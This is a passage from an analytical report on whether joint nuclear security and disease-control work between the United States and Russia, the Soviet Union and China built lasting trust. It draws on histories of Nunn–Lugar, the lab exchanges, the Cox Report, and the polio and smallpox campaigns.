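Weber (2023), in *Reducing the Problem*, gives Nunn–Lugar much of the credit. In 1998, as a Pentagon official, he had spent more than two days at a Russian training base with General Viktor Kholstov, who commanded the country's nuclear, chemical and biological defence troops. Before the Ghouta attack, Weber invited Kholstov to lunch in The Hague and explained in Russian, with none of his own staff present, how the Syrian stockpile might be shipped out and destroyed. Kholstov was sceptical at first and asked hard questions, but Weber believes that by the end of the meal they agreed it was possible.

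In *The Right People and the Right Question*, Countryman (2023), another American participant, recalls that he had not known most of the Russians he negotiated with in Geneva. He chaired the group that worked out how to move and destroy the weapons. The Russian military specialist thought this would take at least twelve months and the American specialist said six, so Countryman settled on nine. He thinks the talks went smoothly because the two countries' interests matched on the weapons, though not on the war, and because officials from their national security councils had already met to discuss the stockpile.

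Notte (2017), in *Russian-American Cooperation in the Middle East*, interviewed officials from both countries about those earlier meetings, held in Vienna, Budapest and Rome in the first half of 2013. The Americans deliberately sent people who had worked on Nunn–Lugar. They reminded the Russians that both sides had wanted to take that work to other countries, and asked what they would do if Syria agreed to disarm. The Russians at first dismissed American intelligence on the stockpile as "rumours", but later accepted it as a basis for discussion. Laura Holgate, a White House official, told Notte that without the trust built in these talks there might still have been a deal, "though not within two weeks".

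But the talks did not lead Russia to act. Throughout this period it insisted that the Syrian government had its weapons under control, and it changed course only when American air strikes seemed close. Notte concludes that the threat of force was decisive. A Russian diplomat told her that when the Syrians asked what they would get for joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, Moscow answered that the Americans would not bomb them, and that they would get nothing else.

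Experience from Nunn–Lugar helped the two governments act quickly once the threat of war had made them want to. Russia's acceptance of the American figures shows some confidence in its American counterparts, though its close ties with Damascus also gave it a way to check the figures. Russia also took part as an equal, and its foreign minister shared the credit, which avoided the complaint that had helped end the work in Russia.

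The project survived the seizure of Crimea because officials on both sides worked to keep it separate. Some Americans wanted to stop all cooperation with Russia, and Holgate had to obtain an exemption to continue. NATO dropped a plan to guard the *Cape Ray* jointly with the Russians, who were reportedly disappointed. As usual, this compartmentalization also kept cooperation from spreading to other areas. In September 2013 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, had listed other subjects on which he hoped the two countries could now cooperate, from nuclear energy to information security. An American official told Notte that by the first half of 2014 nobody was saying, "This chemical weapons operation feels so good, let us do more."

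Both governments also remained wary of each other over the war itself. Russia increased its arms deliveries to Assad during the removal, and when his government faced new accusations after a chemical attack in April 2014, Moscow rejected them as fabricated. A later article by Notte traces how disputes over who had used chemical weapons in Syria broke the consensus in the international body that had overseen the removal, and became part of the wider conflict between Russia and the West. The Arms Control Association's *Syria, Russia, and the Global Chemical Weapons Crisis* (2021) named Syria and Russia as the most prominent challengers of the norm against using such weapons.

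### What continued

Some arrangements outlasted the break of December 2014.

| Arrangement | How long it continued | Why it was easier to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Returning highly enriched uranium from other countries to Russia, and converting the reactors that used it | Removals from Kazakhstan and Poland were still planned in 2015, and reactor conversion abroad continued in late 2016 | The sites were outside Russia, and both governments were helping someone else |
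| Security work with Russia's civilian regulator and a few sites outside Rosatom | Still under way in 2015 | It exposed fewer military secrets |
| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | The two countries led it together from 2006, and its meetings stopped after the 2022 invasion | It dealt mainly with smuggling and emergency response, and did not require access to Russian stores |
| Advance notice of missile launches | From 1988, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue | Neither side wants the other to mistake a test for an attack |

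Most of this work kept Americans away from Russia's most secret sites, and much of it treated Russia as a partner in helping or organising others. That supports the explanations based on spying and resentment. Russia also had a clear self-interest in each case. For example, it did not want terrorists to get uranium from a poorly guarded reactor in Central Asia.

The missile launch notices have lasted longest. Under a 1988 agreement, each country gives the other at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area of any long-range ballistic missile launch. In 2023 Russia stopped sending the notices required by New START but said it would keep sending those required by the 1988 agreement. That agreement is separate, so New START's expiry in 2026 did not end it. It is also older than Nunn–Lugar, so the joint work on nuclear security cannot have produced it. It requires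 very little trust, because a government that expects the worst of its rival has even more reason to keep the rival from misreading a test.

### Did personal ties matter after 2022?

Friendship had shown its limits well before the full-scale invasion. In late April 2014, Siegfried Hecker and a colleague had dinner at the Moscow apartment of Russian friends, who told them they had been "brainwashed" about Ukraine. Hecker and Davis report that every one of their Russian colleagues, including nuclear scientists they had known for up to 25 years, defended Moscow's actions, though some may have felt unable to say anything else. At the dinner, the two sides dropped the subject of Ukraine and returned to discussing nuclear terrorism, where they still agreed there was more to do together. They still trusted each other as colleagues, but that trust had no visible effect on how the Russians judged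 American policy.

Hecker then tried to involve younger people in the relationship. From 2016, his Young Professionals Nuclear Forum brought together eight to ten people from each country twice a year, alternating between Moscow and Stanford. It moved online during the pandemic, and the organisers put it on hold when Russia invaded Ukraine in late February 2022.

In *Siegfried Hecker*, an April interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Mecklin (2022) asked Hecker what the old ties could still do. Hecker said he was in touch with some Russian colleagues but that cooperation had ended, and he was certain Putin would not allow any more. He added that over the previous decade Putin had recast the joint programmes as an American spy operation. Hecker calls this totally false and cites the Russian scientists who describe in his book how the programmes benefited both countries.

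Hecker's view of the Russian state had changed too. After its forces shelled a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, he described Russia as "a country we can no longer count on to be responsible in nuclear matters". He had visited Russia 57 times and still thought well of its scientists, but his friendships with them had not preserved his confidence in their government. Such friendships were therefore unlikely to preserve Washington's confidence.

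Contact still had some value as a source of information. *How to avoid nuclear catastrophe* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, March 2022) reported a senior Russian official's view of Putin's order to put his nuclear forces on special alert. The official, who had spoken with the article's American author in the preceding days, thought Putin probably meant to reinforce his earlier threats against outside interference. Such an explanation can help prevent a dangerous misreading, but that is much less than changing what either government does. Back channels leave few public traces, so old colleagues may have achieved more than is publicly known.

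Hecker still hopes that scientists in Russia's closed nuclear cities will help restart cooperation "once the political matters line up". They may do so, but even those who were thirty when the laboratories began their security work in 1994 are now over sixty.

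## What came of nuclear cooperation between the United States and China?

Siegfried Hecker hoped to build the kind of cooperation with China that the American weapons laboratories had built with Russia, but he got much less. American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together for only a few years in the 1990s before a spying scandal ended the exchange. A second round of work after 2001, on civilian sites, lasted longer and achieved more, but little of it was left by 2026.

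### The Chinese opening

Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with little-known ties to China's weapons programme, first visited Los Alamos in 1978. He then spent sixteen years arranging visits in both directions (Hecker, 2026, *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*). In 1982 Yang got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into the Lop Nur test site, which no Westerner had visited before. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took rock samples home for his old colleagues to analyse. Five more Americans went in 1990, three of them associated with intelligence analysis.

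The Americans gave less in return. They refused a Chinese request for help with the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. In 1994 the Energy Department turned down Chinese weapons scientists' request to see the Nevada test site. China therefore accepted more exposure than the United States did, although it had more to learn from its visitors.

In October 1994 Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The academy's new director, Hu Side, hosted them, and his scientists talked candidly, even about the Tiananmen Square protests. That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, the academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur to test ideas for more advanced warheads. The Chinese had not lied outright, since they had told their guests that they wanted a few more tests before a test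 ban. But the Americans had learned little from the scientists' candour about what the Chinese state was doing that week.

### What the laboratories did together

The State Department had approved an exchange that July. Prindle (1998) describes it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* from the point of view of a manager at Sandia, one of the three American weapons laboratories. One of the exchange's three agreed objectives was to find technical means for "building mutual trust" while protecting each country's secrets. Cooperation with Russia had aimed to prevent theft, and trust was at most a welcome result.

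The Chinese programme was much smaller than the Russian one, and no American money went to China. Officials from six American agencies and offices oversaw it and limited it to arms control and nonproliferation, but Hu's scientists mainly wanted to do basic physics. Hecker complains that, under these restrictions, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had formed with them.

The largest project was a demonstration in summer 1998 at the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy, near Beijing. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, the nuclear material inside it and the instruments to measure it. The Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Together they showed Chinese officials how the parts could work as one security system.

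The cooperation also covered export controls. In August 1997 eighteen scientists traveled 28 hours from Mianyang to a workshop in Beijing, where Americans explained how weapons scientists advise their government on which technologies to control. A representative of the academy said afterwards that its experts knew the critical technologies and "the government has to listen to us." This is close to what Peter Haas's theory predicts, because the Chinese experts were learning from foreign colleagues how to claim a role in policy. But China issued new rules on nuclear exports that same week, so the workshop can hardly have influenced them.

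Chinese openness had limits. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mines in both countries to help monitors tell mining blasts from nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because the data might reveal the size of past explosions. Ten years earlier, Soviet scientists had let Americans place seismic instruments near a working test site. China had conducted fewer than fifty tests and the United States more than a thousand, and a country with a small arsenal has more reason to hide its weaknesses.

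### How contact became evidence of spying

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA in Taiwan evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. Three years later a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox, which had first investigated satellite launches, took up the case. In its public report of May 25, 1999, the committee said that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*.

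The report's chapter *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design* describes two decades of Chinese intelligence collection through espionage, the study of unclassified publications, and "extensive interactions with scientists" from the American weapons laboratories. On this view, a conversation could be part of the intelligence effort even if nobody in it gave away a secret.

On March 6, 1999 the New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there whom the press treated as a suspect. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, though they had him held in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker, who rejects the spying story, still calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

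In April 1999 a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified American nuclear weapon design information through espionage, and had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. But the evidence about the W88 warhead reached the CIA in 1995, before the joint workshops began, so China cannot have got the W88 information from the joint projects, though earlier visits are harder to rule out as a source.

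American participants denied that the exchange had been careless. In *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), Marco Di Capua of the Livermore laboratory replied that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. Another American scientist, who had twice visited the Chinese academy, wrote for the Arms Control Association that the Cox Report treated all visiting Chinese scientists as potential spies and ignored what Americans had learned in China. He had found his hosts, if anything, more forthcoming than Americans were with Chinese visitors. The US embassy had also valued the export control workshop as the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear establishment.

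This defence is accurate but awkward, because it justifies contact as a way to learn about the other side's weapons programme, which is what the Cox Report accused the Chinese of using it for.

Hecker's account also supports the critics' case more than he intends. He thinks China cared less about particular American designs than about how American laboratories trained people and did research, and that the academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines. If he is right, China gained from the contact even when everyone obeyed the rules. Americans who feared Chinese power could reasonably object to that, and better security at Los Alamos would not have resolved their objection.

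The charge hurt the Chinese participants too. Chinese nuclear scientists told Hecker that the public generally believed it and ridiculed the people who had built China's bomb. Even their families and friends seemed to believe it. The government tried to restore their reputations with medals and a gala.

China cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories. NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, also in May 1999, would have strained the exchange in any case. By January 2004 Hu favoured resuming it, but General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, wanted a letter from Washington saying that the past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, who headed the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial". As a candidate, Barack Obama had supported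 resuming the exchange, but his administration did not send the letter either.

The Chinese exchange therefore failed the test of survival more completely than the Russian work did. During the Kosovo war, a Russian general told his American counterpart when technical visits would resume. No one in Washington or Beijing protected the Chinese exchange in a comparable way, and five years later the two governments still could not agree on the wording of a sentence about its history.

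### Cooperation on civilian sites

The second round mostly left out the weapons scientists. In January 2004 the two governments agreed to work together against nuclear terrorism. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first considered it a foreign problem, but the approaching 2008 Beijing Olympics made it more pressing. American and Chinese teams improved security for 7 million curies of radioactive material at 11 facilities near the venues, and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites.

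In January 2011 the governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre (Security Magazine, *U.S., China to Establish Center for Nuclear Security*, 2011). Construction began in December 2013, and the centre opened in Beijing on March 18, 2016. China-US Focus' *China-U.S. Nuclear Security Center Starts Operation* (2016) calls it the largest nuclear project that both governments had funded directly, with room to train about 2,000 people a year from China and the wider region. Xu Dazhe, the head of China's atomic energy authority, told China Daily that the centre was "to a large extent" the outcome of collaboration with the United States (*Nuclear training center on display*, 2016). About ten years earlier, the Bush administration had refused to say in writing that the laboratory exchange was beneficial.

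Yet the cooperation did not extend back to the weapons complex. Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policy, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2016) that the two countries were cooperating in every area except the military one, which arguably mattered most. Hecker believes that Chinese civilian experts passed on what they had learned, and that security improved at all of China's nuclear sites. But he admits that nobody on the American side knows how much the military sites adopted, because the Americans had lost direct contact with those sites.

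### The reactor conversions

China had also built small research reactors, some at home and some for export. Each ran on roughly a kilogram of uranium enriched to about 90%, which is weapons-grade. A kilogram is too little for a bomb, but a thief could combine it with material from elsewhere. American and Chinese engineers worked with the International Atomic Energy Agency to redesign the reactors for low-enriched fuel. They converted one in Beijing in 2016, Ghana's in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018. The old fuel from Ghana and Nigeria went back to China.

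The Nigerian conversion took place in the year that Washington and Beijing began a trade war, so this work survived at least the start of a serious decline in relations. It required little of either government. The Americans did not need to see a Chinese weapons site, the Chinese had built the reactors and already knew them, and Ghana and Nigeria wanted the work done. But politics still limited where such work could be done. Iran and Syria had bought reactors of the same type, and American engineers were unlikely to be invited to either country.

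### What is left in 2026

Washington has since restricted even civilian nuclear dealings with China. In September 2021 its nuclear regulator, citing national security, suspended shipments of radioactive materials to the state-owned China General Nuclear. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends Nuclear Trade With Chinese Group* (2021) links the decision to concern about China's weapons programme. In June 2025 the Commerce Department suspended American firms' licences to sell parts to Chinese nuclear power plants. Zaidi and Kagy (2025), in *US Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Parts Shipments to China*, interpret this as probable retaliation for Chinese delays over rare earths, which would mean Washington tied nuclear trade to rare earths for purely commercial reasons.

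Congress has also barred citizens of China and several other countries from the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories since April 2025. According to an American Institute of Physics account from before the law passed, the energy secretary can grant waivers, and the ban exempts permanent residents and people involved in certain nonproliferation or counterterrorism work. The law leaves room for some threat-reduction work, but there is little political support for such work. *Containment Breach*, a recent congressional report, accuses the Energy Department of letting China exploit American research, and Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.

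In July 2026 Hecker described military and technical nuclear cooperation between the two countries as "essentially nonexistent" and unofficial dialogue as limited. The results of the earlier work have lasted better. China still has a modern training centre, and the weapons-grade fuel is gone from the reactors in Ghana and Nigeria.

### Did it ease talks on nuclear forces?

The best candidate for a result of the cooperation is China's signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, but the laboratories started their first joint projects only in 1997. The American and Chinese positions looked irreconcilable when the treaty negotiations began in 1994, according to Medeiros (2001). Yet in March of that year, before the exchange existed, a senior Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker that China would sign after a few more tests. The treaty gave the laboratories something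 to work on, since several of their projects concerned how to verify it.

Unofficial talks continued after the Cox Report because China had cut ties with the Energy Department's laboratories but not with American academics. Hecker, who moved from Los Alamos to Stanford in 2005, compared notes with Hu Side after each of his visits to North Korea between 2004 and 2010, and both governments got a better picture of that country's programme. But these talks settled nothing about American and Chinese forces. Brad Roberts of the Livermore laboratory reviewed a series of nuclear dialogues that included both officials and outside experts. According to Hecker, Roberts found that they improved understanding but did not significantly reduce strategic mistrust.

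China's arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads to more than 600. China has long declined to negotiate limits because, it says, its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. At Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That went further than many observers had expected, but the statement set no limits, which Trump has called "a very hard thing" (Reuters, *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*). Nothing in the public record connects the promise to the earlier technical cooperation. The expiry of New START and China's buildup are more obvious reasons for the three leaders to talk.

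A more modest proposal does resemble the cooperation of the 1990s. American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visits to each other's nuclear laboratories, according to an October 2026 CNN report relayed in Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites as fears grow*. The Chinese side raised the idea, and the Americans said they were open to discussing test sites too, which they had refused to show Chinese scientists in 1994. There is no agreement yet, and Chinese visitors to the American weapons laboratories would need a waiver or an exemption from the 2025 law.

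China's weapons laboratories also began working with Russia's in the early 1990s, at about the same time as the American exchanges, and were still doing so in 2020, when the Chinese academy sent medical supplies to Russia's nuclear cities. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that China also has an agreement with Russia on advance notice of missile launches but has rebuffed calls for new agreements. Beijing and Moscow were drawing closer politically throughout, which probably explains both the laboratory work and the agreement, though a functionalist could claim the agreement as a success for laboratory work. The political explanation also fits the Chinese view, as Tong Zhao described it, that political agreement has to come first.

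### Are third countries safer ground?

The reactor conversions attracted far less suspicion than the laboratory exchange, probably more because of the kind of work involved than because of its location. The conversions were civilian and gave neither side a look inside the other's weapons programme. The same was true of the security training centre in Beijing. Engineers converted the same type of reactor in Beijing as in Ghana, and neither that conversion nor the training centre caused a scandal like the one of 1999. A joint project in Africa that required the two countries to share warhead designs would have alarmed Congress just as much as one at Los Alamos.

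A smaller advantage of working abroad is that neither government has to act as the other's pupil. Even that is now at risk, because the United States and China compete to sell reactors to the countries that might need help. The American defence act for fiscal year 2026 authorises up to $15.5 million over five years to help countries new to nuclear power set up regulators and train staff. It also orders regular conferences on nuclear safety and security to promote American exports and counter Chinese and Russian influence, according to Morgan Lewis' *National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Creates Holistic Strategy* (2025). Training Ghana's nuclear regulators would once have looked like a natural task for the United States to share with China, but under this law an American offer to do so is partly a way to compete with China for Ghana's business.

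## Did joint work against disease build more lasting trust?

Functionalism should apply better to disease control than to nuclear security, since vaccination is a service that millions of people use. Countries also have a long history of cooperating against disease. The League of Nations helped the Soviet Union fight typhus in the 1920s, years before Moscow joined it. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela 2010) quotes the bacteriologist Hans Zinsser, who wrote in 1935 that countries went on cooperating against epidemics "however hostile or competitive other relationships may become." Zinsser meant this as praise, but he was also describing compartmentalization, in which rivals cooperate on one issue while remaining hostile on others.

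### The polio vaccine trials

In early 1956 three Soviet virologists toured American laboratories to learn how to make Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. Soviet polio cases had risen sharply the year before. In Cincinnati they met Albert Sabin, who had developed a rival vaccine from live but weakened virus. It was cheaper than Salk's and people could swallow it. Sabin could not get permission for mass trials in the United States, partly because so many Americans had already received Salk's vaccine, but the Soviet Union had millions of unvaccinated children and a growing epidemic.

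Both governments watched the exchange closely. The FBI and the State Department approved it despite the Defense Department's warning that the materials and research could help the Soviets make biological weapons (Vargha 2014, *Between East and West*). Drawing on Soviet health ministry files and Sabin's letters, Smirnova (2023), in *Trial Risks, Scientific Competition and Politicization*, reports that Sabin needed the Defense Department's authorisation to send weakened virus to Moscow. He also reported to the Army on his conversations with the Soviet visitors, and to the State Department on the laboratories he saw in the Soviet Union that summer.

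Anatoly Smorodintsev, one of the three visitors, got permission in April 1957 to test the vaccine in closed institutions in Leningrad. By July 1958, about 1,200 children in orphanages had taken it. His colleague and rival Mikhail Chumakov wanted to move faster. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) recounts that he appealed directly to the Kremlin when the Soviet health minister obstructed him. The two men's institutes had vaccinated more than 2 million people by May 1959, and 15 million Soviet citizens received the vaccine in the first year. *Vaccine Diplomacy*, an earlier article by Hotez, gives the eventual total as 100 million people under 20.

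The technical task was therefore a great success, and the scientists clearly came to trust each other. Smirnova calls the letters between Sabin and Chumakov incredibly warm, but a less comfortable exchange is better evidence of trust. Smorodintsev told meetings at the Soviet health ministry that the vaccine was safe. However, he told George Dick, a scientist in Belfast, that one of the vaccinated children had become paralysed, even though this news could have stopped his own trials. He thought the child had caught polio before reaching the orphanage. Dick passed this on to Sabin in July 1958.

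Outside this small group, suspicion persisted on both sides. The Hungarian paediatrician Domokos Boda went to Moscow to help his government choose between the two vaccines. In his memoirs he describes Soviet virologists who trusted Salk's vaccine because the Americans had used it on their own people, and distrusted Sabin's because they had not. Some thought the Americans might be plotting to kill millions of Soviet children. American specialists doubted whether the Soviets had reported their data honestly.

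The WHO responded to the American doubts by sending Dorothy Horstmann, a polio specialist from Yale, to inspect the trials between August and October 1959. Another Yale virologist had suggested her to both the WHO and Chumakov. She judged the vaccine safe and found no reason to doubt the Soviet monitoring, but said it was too early to know how well the vaccine worked. The Soviet scientists had let an American check their work, and other Americans believed the results more readily because of it.

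The best sign of goodwill from the Soviet government was a public apology over a newspaper article. On June 17, 1959, *Izvestia* blamed the "wolf laws of capitalism" for the lack of American trials and gave the impression that Smorodintsev had invented the vaccine. American newspapers reprinted the article, which made Sabin look disloyal. He telegraphed Smorodintsev and Chumakov to ask for a correction. Chumakov supported him, and the Soviet delegation apologised publicly at a WHO session. The apology was mildly embarrassing for Moscow but hardly a concession on national security. In 1967 a Soviet brochure again credited Chumakov and Smorodintsev with the method and left Sabin out.

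Hotez argues that joint US–Russian work since the 1950s has improved foreign relations as well as science. The polio record offers little support for the claim about foreign relations. In May 1960, during the mass vaccination campaign, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and Nikita Khrushchev then abandoned a summit in Paris. The Berlin and Cuban crises followed within two and a half years. Khrushchev's thaw had made the vaccine exchange possible, so the better relations of the late 1950s were more a cause of the cooperation than a result of it.

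Vargha finds that the gaps in the Iron Curtain closed again once the polio problem was solved, but East-West cooperation continued in other areas of virology. *Arbovirology and Cold War Collaborations*, a history of research on tick-borne encephalitis, describes how bilateral exchanges had given way by the mid-1960s to a wider WHO network with Soviet and Western members. Cooperation spread from one virus to others, much as joint nuclear work later spread from one Russian storage site to the next.

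### The campaign against smallpox

In May 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the WHO's annual assembly that the world eradicate smallpox. He was also one of the officials who handled applications for the polio trials, but he made his proposal when those trials had reached only a small number of children, so their success cannot explain it. The Soviet Union had just returned to the WHO after years of boycotting it and wanted to lead an initiative there. It also had a practical reason, because although it had eliminated smallpox at home by 1936, travellers from neighbouring countries still brought in hundreds of cases a year.

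Zhdanov offered 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The freeze-dried Soviet vaccine could survive in hot countries with little refrigeration, and smallpox had no animal host. The American delegation showed little enthusiasm, and in 1959 it stayed silent while others spoke in favour. The US government was funding a campaign against malaria and thought the Soviets could join that if they wanted to cooperate. For several years the smallpox programme had one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field.

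American policy changed in 1965. By then, mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT, the malaria campaign was failing, and American epidemiologists had begun to favour smallpox as a target. The war in Vietnam was damaging the country's reputation, and Lyndon Johnson's officials wanted an inexpensive way to show that the United States believed in international cooperation. Manela's account fits Peter Haas's theory quite well up to this point, since experts had agreed on a policy before politicians wanted one, but the politicians adopted it when it met a need of their own.

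The full campaign began in 1967 under Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist. The Soviets objected that the programme had been their idea and a Russian should run it. Henderson expected trouble the following May when he asked the Soviet delegate, Dmitry Venediktov, to keep supplying vaccine. Venediktov told him that Soviet officials had "checked you out" and considered him honest, and promised full support. Henderson always gave the Soviet Union credit for starting the programme. When some Soviet vaccine was found to be substandard, he settled the matter privately and told his staff not to discuss such problems openly.

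Trust between organisations developed too. A Moscow institute and the US Communicable Disease Center in Atlanta divided the advanced analysis of specimens from the field, so the campaign relied on results from both. The Soviet Union supplied nearly 1.7 billion of the roughly 2 billion doses used. The United States gave $25 million directly to a programme that cost $98 million, and paid a large part of the WHO's contribution.

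Henderson later recalled only one failure in the collaboration, when a Soviet co-author refused to let the final report quote the dissident novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Manela, who worked from the archives, thinks the relationship was more fragile than Henderson suggests. As with the nuclear laboratories, the participants describe the cooperation too favorably, but here the vaccine deliveries and the eradication of smallpox support their main claim that it worked.

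The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. A WHO commission certified the disease's eradication in December 1979, and Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month. By May 1980, when the World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox, the United States had shelved a nuclear arms treaty, restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union and called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. The twelve years of joint work succeeded despite the decline of détente but did not slow that decline.

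Manela attributes the programme's survival partly to neglect. After the two governments approved it, their top leaders showed little further interest, so officials such as Venediktov and Henderson could get on with the work. The head of the American disease centre could even divert staff and money to Bangladesh with little scrutiny. The leaders' inattention protected the programme from political quarrels, but it also meant that the programme gave them no reason to revise their view of the other country. Unlike Velikhov under Gorbachev, Henderson and Venediktov had no influence on security policy and apparently did not seek it.

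CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* (2023), a case study by a Washington think tank, offers the campaign as a model for the United States and China. It gives three reasons the campaign succeeded: each superpower served its own interests, experts worked fairly independently, and the WHO coordinated everyone. The first reason also makes joining the campaign a weak signal of trustworthiness in Kydd's terms, because even an untrustworthy state would have wanted to join. The United States was spending $15–20 million a year to protect its own people from smallpox, so eradication would soon pay for itself.

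### A weapon from the same virus

At least one government in the campaign, the Soviet Union, was untrustworthy in this very field. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons, in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme. The defector Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the programme, said that it had made tons of smallpox virus for use as a weapon. *The Role of Brincidofovir in Preparation for a Potential Smallpox Outbreak* repeats his claim in explaining why governments still want smallpox drugs. Alibek's figures are hard to check, but there is no doubt that the Soviet Union had a large biological weapons programme, because Russia's president admitted it in 1992.

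*Progression of Pathogenic Events in Cynomolgus Macaques Infected with Variola Virus*, a study of the disease in monkeys, says the Soviet Union developed the smallpox weapon after eradication, but military work on the virus probably began earlier. In 1971 ten people caught smallpox in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died. Pyotr Burgasov, a former Soviet deputy health minister, said thirty years later that a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea had caused the outbreak, though some specialists still think a natural source is possible. Soviet authorities contained the outbreak but, whatever its cause, hid it from the WHO's eradication campaign, which depended on finding every case, even though the Soviet Union was supplying most of the campaign's vaccine.

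Most of the doctors who made vaccine or worked in the field probably did not know about the weapons programme, which was highly secret even within the Soviet Union. But Igor Domaradsky, a scientist in the programme, wrote in his memoirs that Zhdanov chaired the council guiding its research in the 1970s. If so, the man who proposed eradicating smallpox later helped direct research on biological weapons. He may have been sincere in 1958, but the Americans could not reliably infer from that what his government would ask of him later.

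Eradication also made the virus more useful as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating around 1980 and people born afterward had no protection. This gave a hostile government an additional motive to take part, though there is no good evidence that Moscow supported the campaign for this reason. The Soviet interest in stopping imported cases is enough to explain the proposal.

Scientific contact could even help a government deceive. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, released anthrax into the air. According to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, a catalogue of laboratory accidents, workers had removed a filter for cleaning and, because of a misunderstanding, it was not replaced. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Burgasov and other Soviet doctors toured the United States with autopsy evidence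 to support this story. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had helped arrange the visit, found their account plausible. American intelligence analysts, who had much less contact with Soviet doctors, had been right to suspect a weapons plant. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, Meselson took a team to the city and showed that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the plant. He had been misled earlier because he was willing to believe his colleagues, but his contacts and persistence also helped him find the truth.

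### Biological threat reduction after 1991

Boris Yeltsin's admission in 1992 seemed to offer a fresh start. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites. British and American experts saw several civilian institutes, and Russian experts made return visits. But Russia never opened its defence ministry's biological laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. A few years later the same ministry began letting Americans into nuclear warhead depots.

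The law may explain much of this difference. Russia was entitled to have nuclear weapons, so an American at a warhead depot would have found nothing forbidden. Any trace of a biological weapon, however, would have been evidence of a treaty violation. Refusing entry did not prove that Russia had kept such weapons, but it prevented the reassurance the visits were supposed to provide.

American grants reached many former weapons scientists at civilian institutes, including the Vector laboratory in Siberia, which now keeps one of the world's two official stocks of smallpox virus. American and Russian scientists there jointly studied the virus and drugs against it. The results were easier to see elsewhere. The United States helped Kazakhstan dismantle a huge anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, and in 2002 an American team worked with Uzbekistan to destroy anthrax that the Soviet military had buried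 on an island in the Aral Sea. These projects made the region safer, but they built trust mostly between the United States and Russia's neighbours.

In the following years the Pentagon's programme turned towards detecting outbreaks. It paid for a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, named after Senator Lugar, which opened in 2011. It also began working with Ukraine under a 2005 agreement. In 2022 the Pentagon said the programme had spent about $200 million there and supported 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. The work included safer storage for dangerous pathogens and training in identifying them.

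In October 2018 the Russian general Igor Kirillov suggested that the Tbilisi laboratory was a cover for biological weapons research. He pointed to 73 deaths among Georgians who had taken a hepatitis C drug. Georgia was running a national campaign to cure the disease with that drug, and many of the patients were already gravely ill. That November Georgia opened the laboratory to 22 experts from 17 countries, who reported that they had seen nothing inconsistent with peaceful purposes. Russia declined Georgia's invitation to send experts.

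After its invasion in February 2022, Russia made much larger accusations against Ukraine, publishing documents that it said showed a military biological programme run by the United States. On March 11 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. The UN later added that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate the Russian material, so its statement was not based on an inspection.

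A group of independent Russian biologists, some of whom still lived in Russia, said that the published lists contained ordinary laboratory strains and showed no sign of weapons work. In September 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention held a formal meeting on the charges at Russia's request but reached no consensus. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation. On November 2 only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained.

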